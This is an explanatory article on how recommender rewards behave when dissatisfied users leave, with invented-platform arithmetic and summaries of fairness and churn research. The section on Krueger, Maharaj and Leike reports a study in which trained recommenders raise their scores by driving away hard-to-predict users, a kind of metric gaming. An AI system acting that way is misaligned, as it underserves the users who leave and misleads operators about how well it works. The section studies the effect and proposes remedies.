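# Reward design for recommender systems when dissatisfied users can leave

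## How a recommender is rewarded, and which users are counted

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks a few items for each user, such as the next video or the posts at the top of a feed, from a catalogue too large to browse. Its operators want users to be pleased with these picks. Nobody can observe that directly for millions of people, so engineers choose something they can measure, such as clicks, minutes watched or survey answers, and train the system to increase it. The number they train it to increase is the reward, and each measured quantity in that number is a reward term. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show each user.

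Choosing a reward is hard even with a fixed audience, and it is harder when dissatisfied users can leave. Most measurements no longer include users who have left. A policy therefore affects its own reward both by how well it serves users and by changing which users are measured.

### From predictions to a ranking

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommendation code, so its feed is a convenient example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes what happens when a user opens the For You timeline. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. Machine-learning models then rank the posts by predicting how the user would react to each one. Filters before and after ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe. Finally, the software mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

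The ranking itself comes down to a weighted sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the platform puts on that action. In the code X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Take two made-up posts. The first has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, which gives a score of 0.33. The second has no chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 40% of a like, and scores 0.25. The first post wins. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply down to 5.0. If the other two weights stay where they were, the first post falls to 0.16 and the second now wins, although no prediction about the user has changed. Li and Gao put the distinction well: the predictions are forecasts,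 while the weights are a judgement by the platform about what each reaction is worth.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses a learning algorithm to help decide how much each of its predictions counts. Eight models predict watch time, likes, follows, comments and so on, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned policy that sets the eight weights for each request, depending on the user. Pinterest takes a middle course. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for good weights using an optimisation tool outside the ranking model. In all these systems, the prediction models are trained to be accurate, and the choice of reward determines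 how their predictions are used.

The system logs whether the user watched, skipped or replied, and engineers retrain it on the log. The log holds reactions only to items that an earlier version of the system showed, so it is not a neutral sample of users' tastes. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep learning for recommender systems*, an account of practice at Netflix, that this loop can amplify any biases the earlier version had.

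### One recommendation or many visits

The simplest learner that fits this setting is a contextual bandit. It is named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them must play to find out which pays best. The context is whatever the system knows about the user and the moment. The learner sees the context, picks an item, and observes a reward. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) describes this as treating each recommendation as a one-step decision. The learner finds out only about items it shows, so it must sometimes try an uncertain item instead of a safe one.

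A bandit doesn't account for how a recommendation affects the user's later behavior. Suppose a video with a misleading title gets a click but makes the user trust the service less. If the bandit is rewarded for clicks, that recommendation still earns the full reward. Designers can partly fix this by including a prediction of later outcomes in the reward, as Netflix does.

Reinforcement learning extends the problem to sequences. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, set out the standard form. At each step $t$ the user is in some state $s_t$ (interests, recent history, time of day). The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of showing item $a$ in state $s$. The user's reaction yields a reward $r_t$ and also moves the user into a new state, in a way the system does not know in advance. Training then aims at the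 sum of rewards along the whole path:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count today. With $\gamma = 0$, only the present step matters, so the problem reduces to a single step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its full value, and one fifty steps away for about 0.5%. With $\gamma = 0.95$, those figures are 60% and 8%.

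How much the discount factor matters for retention depends on what counts as a step. *RecoMind* (2025), a reinforcement-learning framework for recommenders, treats each session as a separate episode that ends when the user exits the platform. Such a system can plan over a whole session without taking into account whether the user comes back. Cai and colleagues wanted to optimize for return visits, so they summed rewards across sessions, with no discount between requests within a session and a factor of 0.95 from one session to the next. Discounting at every request would have left almost no weight on future visits over a long session of short videos. In a simulator they built from public Kuaishou logs, a learner with $\gamma = 0$, trained only to shorten the wait until the next visit, brought users back after 2.001 days on average. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average was 1.961 days, and the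 share of users who returned the next day rose from 59.6% to 60.1%. These differences are modest but in the direction the theory predicts.

### What operators measure about users

Departure, which the industry calls churn, is a user's lasting exit from the service. A subscription business can tell when a user left, but the user may not have chosen to leave. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) put Netflix's monthly churn in the low single digits and attributed much of it to failed payments, not to members who chose to cancel. Users of a free app seldom announce that they are leaving, so analysts have to pick a cutoff. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial music platform and counted a user as gone after 30 consecutive days without activity. That rule will miscount a few people who were only on a long trip.

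Retention is the share of users who are active again after a stated interval. Kuaishou tracks it at one day and at seven days. Return time is the gap between the end of one visit and the start of the next, so a shorter return time means more frequent visits. Daily active users is the number of distinct people who open the service on a given day, however many times each person opens it. Pinterest tracks weekly and monthly versions of this count. Because retention is a proportion rather than a count, it can change differently from daily active users when the size of the audience changes.

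All of these outcomes arrive late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation. A user who returns on Tuesday may have seen sixty videos on Monday. Cai and colleagues compare the problem to the game of Go, where the result comes only at the end and is hard to credit to any one move. They add that events outside the app also affect return times, and that weekends differ from weekdays. Designers therefore often train on a proxy reward, a signal they can observe quickly and use in place of the slow outcome. Pinterest's proxies include saves and further browsing after a user opens an item.

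### The policy helps decide who is measured

Wang and colleagues define their ideal retention objective for a single user as the expected discounted sum of a quantity that is 1 when the user comes back within some window and 0 otherwise. An operator has many users, so it must decide which ones to add or average over. Ma (2024) observes in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* that most of the research literature assumes a fixed set of users or a fixed distribution of them. Under that assumption, the question of which users to count doesn't arise. On a real service, people arrive and leave all the time, and poor recommendations are one reason they leave.

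Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, wrote this down for machine-learning services in general. For each group $k$ of users,

$$\text{users next round} = \text{users now} \times \nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the average error that the group experiences, $\nu$ is the fraction who stay (lower when the error is higher) and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. Nothing in the equation looks alarming. But the service retrains each round on whoever is present, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model, which then serves it worse. In one simulation the authors started two groups at equal size and with similarly high accuracy for both. Chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller. The retrained classifier shifted towards the other, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from the smaller group at all.

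That was a toy classification task, so its result is not a forecast for any particular app. But the mechanism requires few conditions. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) likewise models the chance that users stay as a decreasing function of the error they meet. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds that the operator no longer has access to the data of users who have stopped taking part. A team that minimises average error over its present users will produce this effect even if no one intends it.

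Data from a deployed service also provide some evidence for this. Shashidhar and colleagues used logs of about 410 million interactions on the music platform to compare listeners who mostly played popular tracks with those who mostly played niche ones. Close to half of the niche listeners left, compared with a quarter of the popular-taste listeners. The comparison is observational, and people with unusual taste may leave for reasons that no ranking could fix, such as gaps in the catalogue. The researchers also fitted a mathematical model to the data, in which niche users stop coming altogether once the majority's share of the user base passes a certain threshold.

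When users leave, the recommender loses data and its reward also changes. If the reward is the average satisfaction of current users, it can go up when the least satisfied leave.

### Three policies on an invented platform

The platform below and all its numbers are invented. The example lets readers compare different reward terms on the same facts and check the arithmetic by hand.

Every week, 40 easy-to-please users and 40 hard-to-please users join. Few items satisfy hard-to-please users, and they are likely to leave when dissatisfied. The operator can run one of three policies. Policy A serves easy-to-please users first. Policy B serves both types. Policy C builds habit, so easy-to-please users leave less often than under A or B, even though it satisfies fewer of them.

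To find how many users each policy ends up with, write $N$ for the current number of users of one type, $a$ for weekly arrivals and $d$ for the fraction who leave each week. Next week's number is $N - dN + a$, which is the equation of Hashimoto and colleagues with $1 - d$ as the fraction who stay. The number stops changing when departures equal arrivals, $dN = a$, and so

$$N = \frac{a}{d}.$$

Ma defines a recommender's steady state by applying the same condition to each type of user separately. For hard-to-please users under Policy A, this gives 40 / 0.5 = 80 users. If the platform starts empty, their number goes 40, 60, 70, 75 and so on towards 80, where 40 leave and 40 join every week. The formula can also be read as arrivals multiplied by the average length of stay, since a user who leaves with probability $d$ each week stays $1/d$ weeks on average.

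| Policy | User type | Satisfied in a week | Leave in a week | Average stay | Steady-state users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (serves easy users first) | Easy | 85% | 4% | 25 weeks | 1,000 |
| A | Hard | 20% | 50% | 2 weeks | 80 |
| B (serves both) | Easy | 80% | 4% | 25 weeks | 1,000 |
| B | Hard | 50% | 10% | 10 weeks | 400 |
| C (builds habit) | Easy | 50% | 2% | 50 weeks | 2,000 |
| C | Hard | 30% | 8% | 12.5 weeks | 500 |

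The two types join in equal numbers under every policy, but hard-to-please users make up about 7% of the steady-state population under A, 29% under B and 20% under C. Any metric that an operator computes over current users weights them by those shares, even though they are half of the people who joined.

The table relies on several simplifications. Arrivals do not depend on the policy, so there is no word of mouth, and users never change type. A person who leaves and later returns counts as a new arrival, a convention Ma also uses. Satisfaction and departure are deliberately separate inputs. In Ma's model, too, the chance of leaving depends partly on recommendation quality and partly on personal circumstances that the system cannot observe.

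The departure rates are high compared with those of a subscription service. A loss of 4% a week comes to about 15% over four weeks, several times the monthly churn that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt gave for Netflix. The ratio between the two types' departure rates is easier to compare with real data. The music platform lost half of its niche listeners and a quarter of the others, so if both groups left at constant rates, niche listeners left about 2.4 times as fast. Policy B's ratio is close to that, at 10% against 4%. Under Policy C the ratio is 4, and under Policy A it is 12.5, which is much higher than in the music logs.

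## Average satisfaction and the gain from losing dissatisfied users

For an operator who wants satisfied users, the simplest reward is the share of current users who are satisfied. If $N_k$ is the number of current users of type $k$, and $s_k$ is the fraction of them whom the policy satisfies in a week, this reward is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k N_k s_k}{\sum_k N_k}.$$

In its steady state on the invented platform, Policy A satisfies 850 of 1,000 easy-to-please users and 16 of 80 hard-to-please users, for an average satisfaction of 0.80 (866 of 1,080). Policy B satisfies 1,000 of 1,400 users, or 0.71, and Policy C satisfies 1,150 of 2,500, or 0.46. An operator who maximised the average would therefore run Policy A. Yet B satisfies 50% of hard-to-please users, compared with 20% under A, and its rate among easy-to-please users is only five percentage points lower. A has the higher average because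 most of its hard-to-please users have left.

The arithmetic holds for any average. Suppose $n$ users have average satisfaction $m$, and a user with satisfaction $s$ leaves. The average over the others is

$$m + \frac{m - s}{n - 1},$$

which is higher than $m$ whenever $s$ was below it. Nobody who stayed is any better served. This is a composition effect: the average changed because of who was counted, and nobody's experience did.

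In the steady state, each type's weight in the average is its arrivals multiplied by its average stay. Under Policy A, each easy-to-please arrival therefore has 12.5 times the weight of a hard-to-please one.

Composition effects also appear in data from real platforms. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political argument on Reddit, attributed the changes in polarisation in its data to changes in who kept posting, not to people changing their opinions. Users who left were more polarised than those who stayed, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The study did not measure satisfaction or compare recommenders, so it is evidence only that a platform-wide trend can appear when individuals have not changed.

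### Switching from Policy B to Policy A

Suppose the platform is in Policy B's steady state and the operator switches to Policy A. In the first week, the platform still has the same 1,400 users. A satisfies 850 of the easy-to-please users and 80 of the 400 hard-to-please ones, so average satisfaction drops from 0.71 to 0.66. Then half of the hard-to-please users leave and 40 new ones join, leaving 240.

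| Week under Policy A | Easy-to-please users | Hard-to-please users | Satisfied users | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 930 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 240 | 898 | 0.724 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 160 | 882 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 120 | 874 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 870 | 0.791 |
| Long run | 1,000 | 80 | 866 | 0.802 |

Average satisfaction is above its old level by the second week and keeps rising, even though the number of satisfied users falls every week.

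The overall gain of 0.088 has two parts. If the user mix had stayed as it was under B, the switch would have lowered average satisfaction by 0.050. The change in the mix added 0.138. An operator who compared only the averages from before and long after the switch would record an improvement of almost nine percentage points. The measured change depends heavily on when the operator measures it, and Ma shows that A/B tests run during such a transition can give misleading results.

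### Which learners can find the gain

A one-step learner, with a discount factor of zero, keeps Policy B because it scores 0.714 in the first week and Policy A scores 0.664. A far-sighted learner also counts the later weeks. Switching to A loses 0.050 in the first week but gains 0.010 in the second and 0.046 in the third, and the gain grows towards 0.088 a week. A permanent switch to A is therefore better once the weekly discount factor exceeds about 0.56, which is a low threshold for a system designed to plan over weeks.

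This calculation assumes that the reward is an average over the users who are present. If a learner instead adds up each user's rewards over time, a departure lowers its total as long as rewards are positive, because it loses everything that user would have contributed later. The incentive to lose dissatisfied users comes from combining a long horizon with an average whose denominator shrinks when people leave.

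Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a learner can come to exploit a gain of this kind when its designers meant it to ignore the future. In their example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive "present" if acting on it would raise the score, and "hidden" if the learner does not act on it even though it is present. The incentive to change the user base is usually hidden in a one-step learner, because the benefit arrives after the step on which the learner is trained.

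The researchers first tested this in a minimal game. At each step the learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds one point at the next step, so it has the same structure as the switch from B to A. A learner trained only on the current step should always defect, and ordinary training almost always produced that result. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated even though each still trained only on immediate reward, because the outer loop had selected those that happened to give up points now for higher scores later.

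Their content-recommendation experiment used ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulator drew a user, choosing loyal types more often, and the recommender picked an article for the top position. That user type's loyalty then rose or fell depending on its interest in the article, and its interest in similar articles rose slightly. The researchers ran twenty recommenders at a time, with and without the outer loop, and repeated the comparison over twenty trials.

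After a few hundred steps the user base had typically collapsed to a single type. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and the user base changed faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained with the outer loop also changed the user base more for the same accuracy, while below 60% they changed it less. The authors stress that they built the possibility of drift into the simulator, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens on real services. It does isolate the effect of the training method, because the score was the same in both conditions.

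Real recommenders also have outer loops, such as Pinterest's search for good ranking weights or a product team that launches whichever version has the best monthly figures. If those figures are averages over current users, and each version runs long enough for people to leave, selection can favour versions that lose dissatisfied users, even if nobody on the team wants that outcome. This is an inference from the experiment and the arithmetic above.

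Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The designer runs several copies of the environment and rotates the learners among them, so that a learner that works to change one user base has moved to another before the benefit arrives. In the minimal game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection at every step. The remedy failed in the content-recommendation experiment. It did not noticeably slow the change in the user base when the outer loop was running, and it mainly made learning worse when the outer loop was absent. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies grow different over time, so a recommender that suits one user base no longer suits the next. A live platform would also need separate user populations to rotate among, which few services could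 arrange.

### Why training on average error shrinks a group

So far each policy has been fixed, but a deployed recommender also retrains on the users who remain. This adds a second mechanism, which Hashimoto and colleagues analysed with their retention equation from the first section.

In one of their examples, half of the users want the number −1 and half want +1, but the service must give everyone the same number. A user's loss is the squared distance from what that user wanted, and a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays. The number that minimises average loss is the mean of what current users want. With equal groups, the mean is 0 and every user has a loss of 1.

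If the first group grows to 60% by chance, the mean moves to −0.2. The first group's loss falls to 0.64 and the second group's rises to 1.44, so 53% of the first group stay but only 24% of the second. If each group keeps receiving as many new users as would have kept an even split stable, the first group's share rises to 60.6% in the next round and keeps rising after that. If loss is measured by absolute distance instead of squared distance, the number that minimises average loss jumps to −1 as soon as the first group is larger by any amount.

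They show more generally that an even split is unstable if two effects are large enough: how much improving the service for one group worsens it for the other, and how strongly loss affects the decision to stay. Random fluctuations are then sufficient to start the drift.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* later proved that, under fairly mild conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. Some standard fairness rules, such as giving both groups the same false-positive rate, do not prevent this. To prevent it, a rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave, and an operator may not know what that is.

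Early growth in visits may not last, either. In one simulation by Shashidhar and colleagues, majority and niche users both visited more often at first. As the mix of visits changed, the recommender's best fit moved towards the majority, and niche users then visited less often until they stopped coming. The researchers suggest equalising error rates between the groups, and report that this reduced the bias in their experiments.

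### Training for the worst-served users

Equalising error rates requires knowing who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted a method that works without labels, since a service often does not know which of its users form a poorly served minority. They replaced the average over the current mix of users, $P$, with the worst average over any mix $Q$ that is not too far from it:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{dro}}(\theta; r) = \sup_{Q:\, D(Q \| P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)], \qquad D(Q \| P) = \int \left(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\right)^2 dP.$$

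Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell(\theta; Z)$ for its loss on an interaction $Z$. The chi-squared divergence $D$ measures how strongly $Q$ reweights the users. Distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to make this worst case as small as possible.

The designer sets the radius $r$ from the smallest group worth protecting. If that group's share is $\alpha_{\min}$, then

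$$r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}} - 1\right)^2,$$

so protecting a group of 20% means $r = 16$. The reason is that one way to reweight the users is to count only the members of a single group. For a minority with a share of at least $\alpha_{\min}$, that reweighting lies within the radius. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as the group's own average loss, and pushing down the worst case puts a ceiling on the loss of every such group, whoever its members are.

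The same quantity has a second form that is easier to train on:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{dro}}(\theta; r) = \inf_{\eta} \left\{ C \left(\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\ell(\theta; Z) - \eta)_+^2\right]\right)^{1/2} + \eta \right\}.$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The constant is $C = \sqrt{1 + r}$, following the convention in *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021). The calculation ignores interactions with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ and squares the excess for those above it, so training concentrates on the people the model serves worst.

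Hashimoto and colleagues also showed when this keeps a group from shrinking away. Let $b_k$ be the group's arrivals per round, $B$ the arrivals of all groups together, and $\nu_{\max}$ an upper limit on the fraction of any group that stays. The group's share remains above $\alpha_{\min}$ if the fraction who stay is at least

$$1 - \frac{(1 - \nu_{\max})\, b_k}{\alpha_{\min} B}.$$

On the invented platform, hard-to-please users are half of arrivals, and under Policies A and B at most 96% of either type stay each week. To keep hard-to-please users above 20% of all users, the formula requires 90% of them to stay each week. Policy B just about reaches that figure, while Policy A keeps 50%. The condition is stricter than necessary here, since 84% would be enough. It is hard to check on a real service because the operator would have to know how loss affects whether users stay.

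In simulations of the two-group classification task described in the first section, a model trained on average loss usually became inaccurate for the minority after about 300 rounds. Robust training held accuracy at about 80%, and a minority of 1% of users still got 75% accuracy.

The researchers then tested autocomplete systems on people. They built ten from a corpus of 366,361 tweets, five with average-loss training and five with robust training. Within each set of five, the share of tweets in African-American English ranged from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, retyped ten tweets in either African-American or Standard-American English using one of the systems. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and put them into their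 retention equation to simulate how the user base would change.

For African-American English, median satisfaction was 4.0 with robust training, compared with 3.7 with average-loss training, and retention was 0.85, compared with 0.7. Both measures fell slightly for Standard-American English. These results are encouraging, but "retention" here is what workers said they intended to do after a short paid task, and nobody left or came back. The workers were also assigned a dialect to type, which may not have been their own. Their comments suggest they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, so part of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what people liked.

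On the invented platform, a reward equal to the satisfaction of the worst-served type would be 0.20 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.30 for C, so B would score highest. This reward can also favour a policy that leaves other users much less satisfied. A fourth policy that satisfied 51% of hard-to-please users and 52% of easy-to-please users would score higher than B, although it would raise the hard-to-please figure by only one percentage point and lower the easy-to-please figure by 28. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their objective to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off group, and they acknowledge that it is open to the same long-standing criticism of being too averse to risk.

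The robust version has another weakness when satisfaction is recorded as yes or no. With $r = 16$, the permitted reweightings for each of the three policies include one that counts only the dissatisfied answers. The worst-case loss is then 1 for A, B and C, so the objective cannot be used to choose between them. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the worst-case bound is loose for losses that take only the values zero and one. A designer would need a graded measure, such as each user's predicted probability of being satisfied.

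Outliers are a more practical problem. A very high loss may come from a neglected user, but it may equally come from a bot or a logging error. Zhai and colleagues measured the effect of outliers using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Robust training gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training, even for the worst-served group. After the researchers removed the 1,000 worst-fitting examples from the 5,049 in the training set, robust training became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, robust training did much worse, while ordinary training did only slightly worse.

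Their fix is to discard a small fraction of the highest losses in each training batch and apply the robust objective to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability on three datasets. In a recommender, however, the discarded losses may come from the hardest-to-please users, whom the method was supposed to protect. A later thesis, *Contextures* (2025), questions more broadly whether robust training methods generalise better when the population shifts.

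Results on recommendation data are more favourable. Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, tested a streaming variant on two large datasets and improved both worst-case and overall results, so helping the worst-served users need not harm others. Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2024), in *Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation*, found that weighting training examples equally can serve mainstream users better than viewers of niche content. They compared three robust methods. Two of them, including the streaming variant, need group labels and have difficulty handling users who belong to several groups. The third trains on the examples with the highest losses and needs no labels, so it is the easiest to apply to hard-to-please users, who are not labelled. These gains are in how well a model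 predicts for users already in a dataset, and it remains unknown whether more of those users would stay.

### Averaging over everyone who arrived

Another remedy changes who is counted. The operator can weight each type by its arrivals, so that people who left keep their place in the average:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{arrivals}} = \frac{\sum_k a_k s_k}{\sum_k a_k}.$$

Since the two types join in equal numbers, this average is the midpoint of their satisfaction rates, which is 0.525 for Policy A, 0.65 for Policy B and 0.40 for Policy C. Policy B now has the highest reward, and Policy A's reward does not rise when a hard-to-please user leaves, because a departure does not change the number who arrived.

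It is hard to estimate $s_k$ for people who have left. One estimate uses only newcomers in their first week, when nearly everyone who joined can still be measured. This avoids most of the selection, but it leaves out later weeks, when the recommender has more data about its users. Another estimate gives more weight to current users who are likely to leave, to represent similar people who already have. In a steady state, weighting each user by their weekly chance of leaving gives exactly the arrival-weighted average. However, an operator would have to predict that chance for each user, and it depends partly on circumstances the service cannot observe.

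Users who stay may also differ from those who left in what the operator wants to measure. Of the 40 hard-to-please users who join in a week under Policy A, eight are satisfied and 20 leave. The three-policy example does not specify whether satisfied users are more likely to stay, but if all eight did, a survey of the 20 who remain would show 40% satisfied, twice the true figure for the group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same selection in a simulated recommender with two groups. In both groups, the people with a strong interest in the content remained, so knowing a user's group would not have been enough to correct the sample.

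Recent theory on learning from a selected population gives little reason to expect more retraining to solve this. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, studied models that change the population they are trained on and observe outcomes for only part of it. Retraining on the observed part alone can bias the model, and it undermines the usual guarantee that repeated retraining will converge. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, asked how much an app's existing users can reveal about potential ones when both groups react to its predictions. In their worst case, existing users behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the operator's data make the model look accurate when it is wrong about the wider population.

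Arrivals may not stay fixed either. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in the other. The first group has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and the second 50%, and anyone who gets none leaves. A newcomer takes each vacant place and is more likely to come from whichever group is already larger. The first group's expected share falls from 49.5% to 47.0% after one round and keeps falling. If a real service attracts newcomers in this way, a policy that drives out hard-to-please users will also reduce the number of such users who join. The arrival-weighted average will then rise, as the simple average does, merely because hard-to-please users make up a smaller share. An operator could guard against this by fixing the weights in advance, for instance at the mix of arrivals before the new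 policy began.

A service could also look for information about absent users elsewhere. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) modelled several platforms that compete for the same people. They proved that a platform can end up with low loss on its own users and arbitrarily high loss on the whole population, even when there is a model that would serve everyone well. The platform cannot learn about people who never choose it, so it gives them no reason to start. They propose that the platform query competitors' models and train partly on the answers. This narrowed the gap in experiments on film ratings, census records and product reviews, but their proof for the method requires informative competitors, such as a known market leader. That requirement may not hold for hard-to-please users, because if no service satisfies them, a competitor's predictions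 will be poor evidence of what would.

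## Charging the system for departures

An arrival-weighted average still counts departed users, but the operator has to estimate how satisfied they would have been. Penalizing the recommender for departures avoids that estimate, because the operator only needs to know who has left.

Designers can make departures costly in two ways. An implicit charge comes from adding up each user's rewards until that user leaves, so that losing one costs whatever they would have brought in later. An explicit penalty subtracts a fine $c$ whenever someone leaves. For a user who stays $T$ steps, the two totals are

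$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t}_{\text{implicit charge}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t - c\,\gamma^T}_{\text{explicit penalty}}.$$

Suppose the system on the invented platform receives a reward of 1 for each week a user is satisfied. If a fraction $s$ of users are satisfied and a fraction $d$ leave each week, a new user brings an average total reward of $s/d$ without discounting, or $s/(1-\gamma(1-d))$ with a weekly discount factor $\gamma$.

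| Policy | Satisfied weeks, easy newcomer | Satisfied weeks, hard newcomer | Average newcomer | Average newcomer, $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.25 | 0.40 | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| B | 20.00 | 5.00 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| C | 25.00 | 3.75 | 14.4 | 4.8 |

Policy B now beats Policy A at every discount factor, so a policy no longer gains by losing hard-to-please users on this platform. Without discounting, though, Policy C ranks first. It satisfies fewer than half of its users in any week but keeps them for a long time. B beats C when the weekly discount factor is below about 0.992. At that factor, a reward a year away still counts for two-thirds of its value.

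### Clicks until the user leaves

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied the implicit charge in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*. In their model, users arrive one at a time, and each has a type that the recommender cannot see. At each step the recommender picks a category, such as economics or sports articles. A user of type $x$ clicks on category $a$ with probability $P_{a,x}$. A click gives a reward of 1, and the user stays for another recommendation. If the user doesn't click, the reward is 0 and the user leaves for good with probability $\Lambda_{a,x}$. The return from a user is the number of clicks before they leave, with no discounting.

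If all users have the same type, the best policy shows one category forever. Each recommendation ends the user's stay with probability $\Lambda_a(1-P_a)$, so the expected return is

$$\frac{P_a}{\Lambda_a(1-P_a)}.$$

A hypothetical category that gets a click half the time and loses the user after every miss averages one click per user. Another that gets a click only 30% of the time but loses 30% of users after each miss averages 1.43. A less popular category can therefore produce more clicks if users are less likely to leave after a miss.

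With several types, each click also tells the recommender something about who the user is. The authors illustrate this with two types, two categories and certain departure after the first miss. These are the click probabilities:

| | Type $x$ (40% of arrivals) | Type $y$ (60% of arrivals) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

When every miss ends the stay, a fixed category with click probability $p$ earns $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$ clicks. Averaging over the types gives

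$$V_1 = 0.4\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.5} + 0.6\cdot\frac{0.28}{0.72} \approx 0.633, \qquad V_2 = 0.4\cdot\frac{0.4}{0.6} + 0.6\cdot\frac{0.39}{0.61} \approx 0.650.$$

Always recommending category 2 is better than always recommending category 1, but a policy that switches does slightly better still. Type $x$ clicks on category 2 a little more often than type $y$, so each click makes it a little more likely that the user is type $x$. After six clicks in a row, that probability has risen from 40% to about 44%. Switching to category 1 then increases expected future clicks on average, because it raises them from 0.67 to 1 for a type-$x$ user and lowers them from 0.64 to 0.39 for a type-$y$ user.

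The gain over always showing category 2 is only about 17 clicks per million users, because only about one user in 270 clicks six times in a row. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the example to prove that fixed policies are not always optimal, and any positive gain is enough to prove this.

The direction of the switch matters more for hard-to-please users. Type $x$ users are easier to please with either category, so they are more likely to stay after each recommendation. Each time a user stays, the recommender correctly raises its estimate of the probability that the user is type $x$, and it eventually switches to the category type $x$ prefers. At that point 56% of the remaining users are still type $y$, and they now get the category they like less.

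The paper also gives the best policy for every other case with two user types and two categories in which users leave after the first miss. If both types prefer the same category, the recommender should always show it. If one type clicks more on both categories, as in the example, the recommender should switch at most once, to that type's favourite. If each category appeals more to a different type, the recommender should always show the same category, and the type that prefers the other category never sees it.

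*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example in which this leaves one type of user with almost no likes. Two types arrive in equal numbers, and a user leaves at the first dislike. The first type likes category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79, while the second type likes them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.81. Always showing category 2 earns 4.01 likes per user, spread fairly evenly. Always showing category 1 earns 9.55 and is optimal. It raises the first type from 3.8 likes per user to 19 and cuts the second from 4.3 to 0.11. Nine in ten users of the second type leave after one recommendation, although most of them would have liked category 2. The implicit charge valued each of those users at 4.3 likes, which was less than the gain from each user of the first type.

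In that example, the operator knows all the probabilities. An operator who doesn't must learn them from users. Theorists measure the reward lost while learning as regret, the gap between what the best policy would have earned from $T$ users and what the learner earned.

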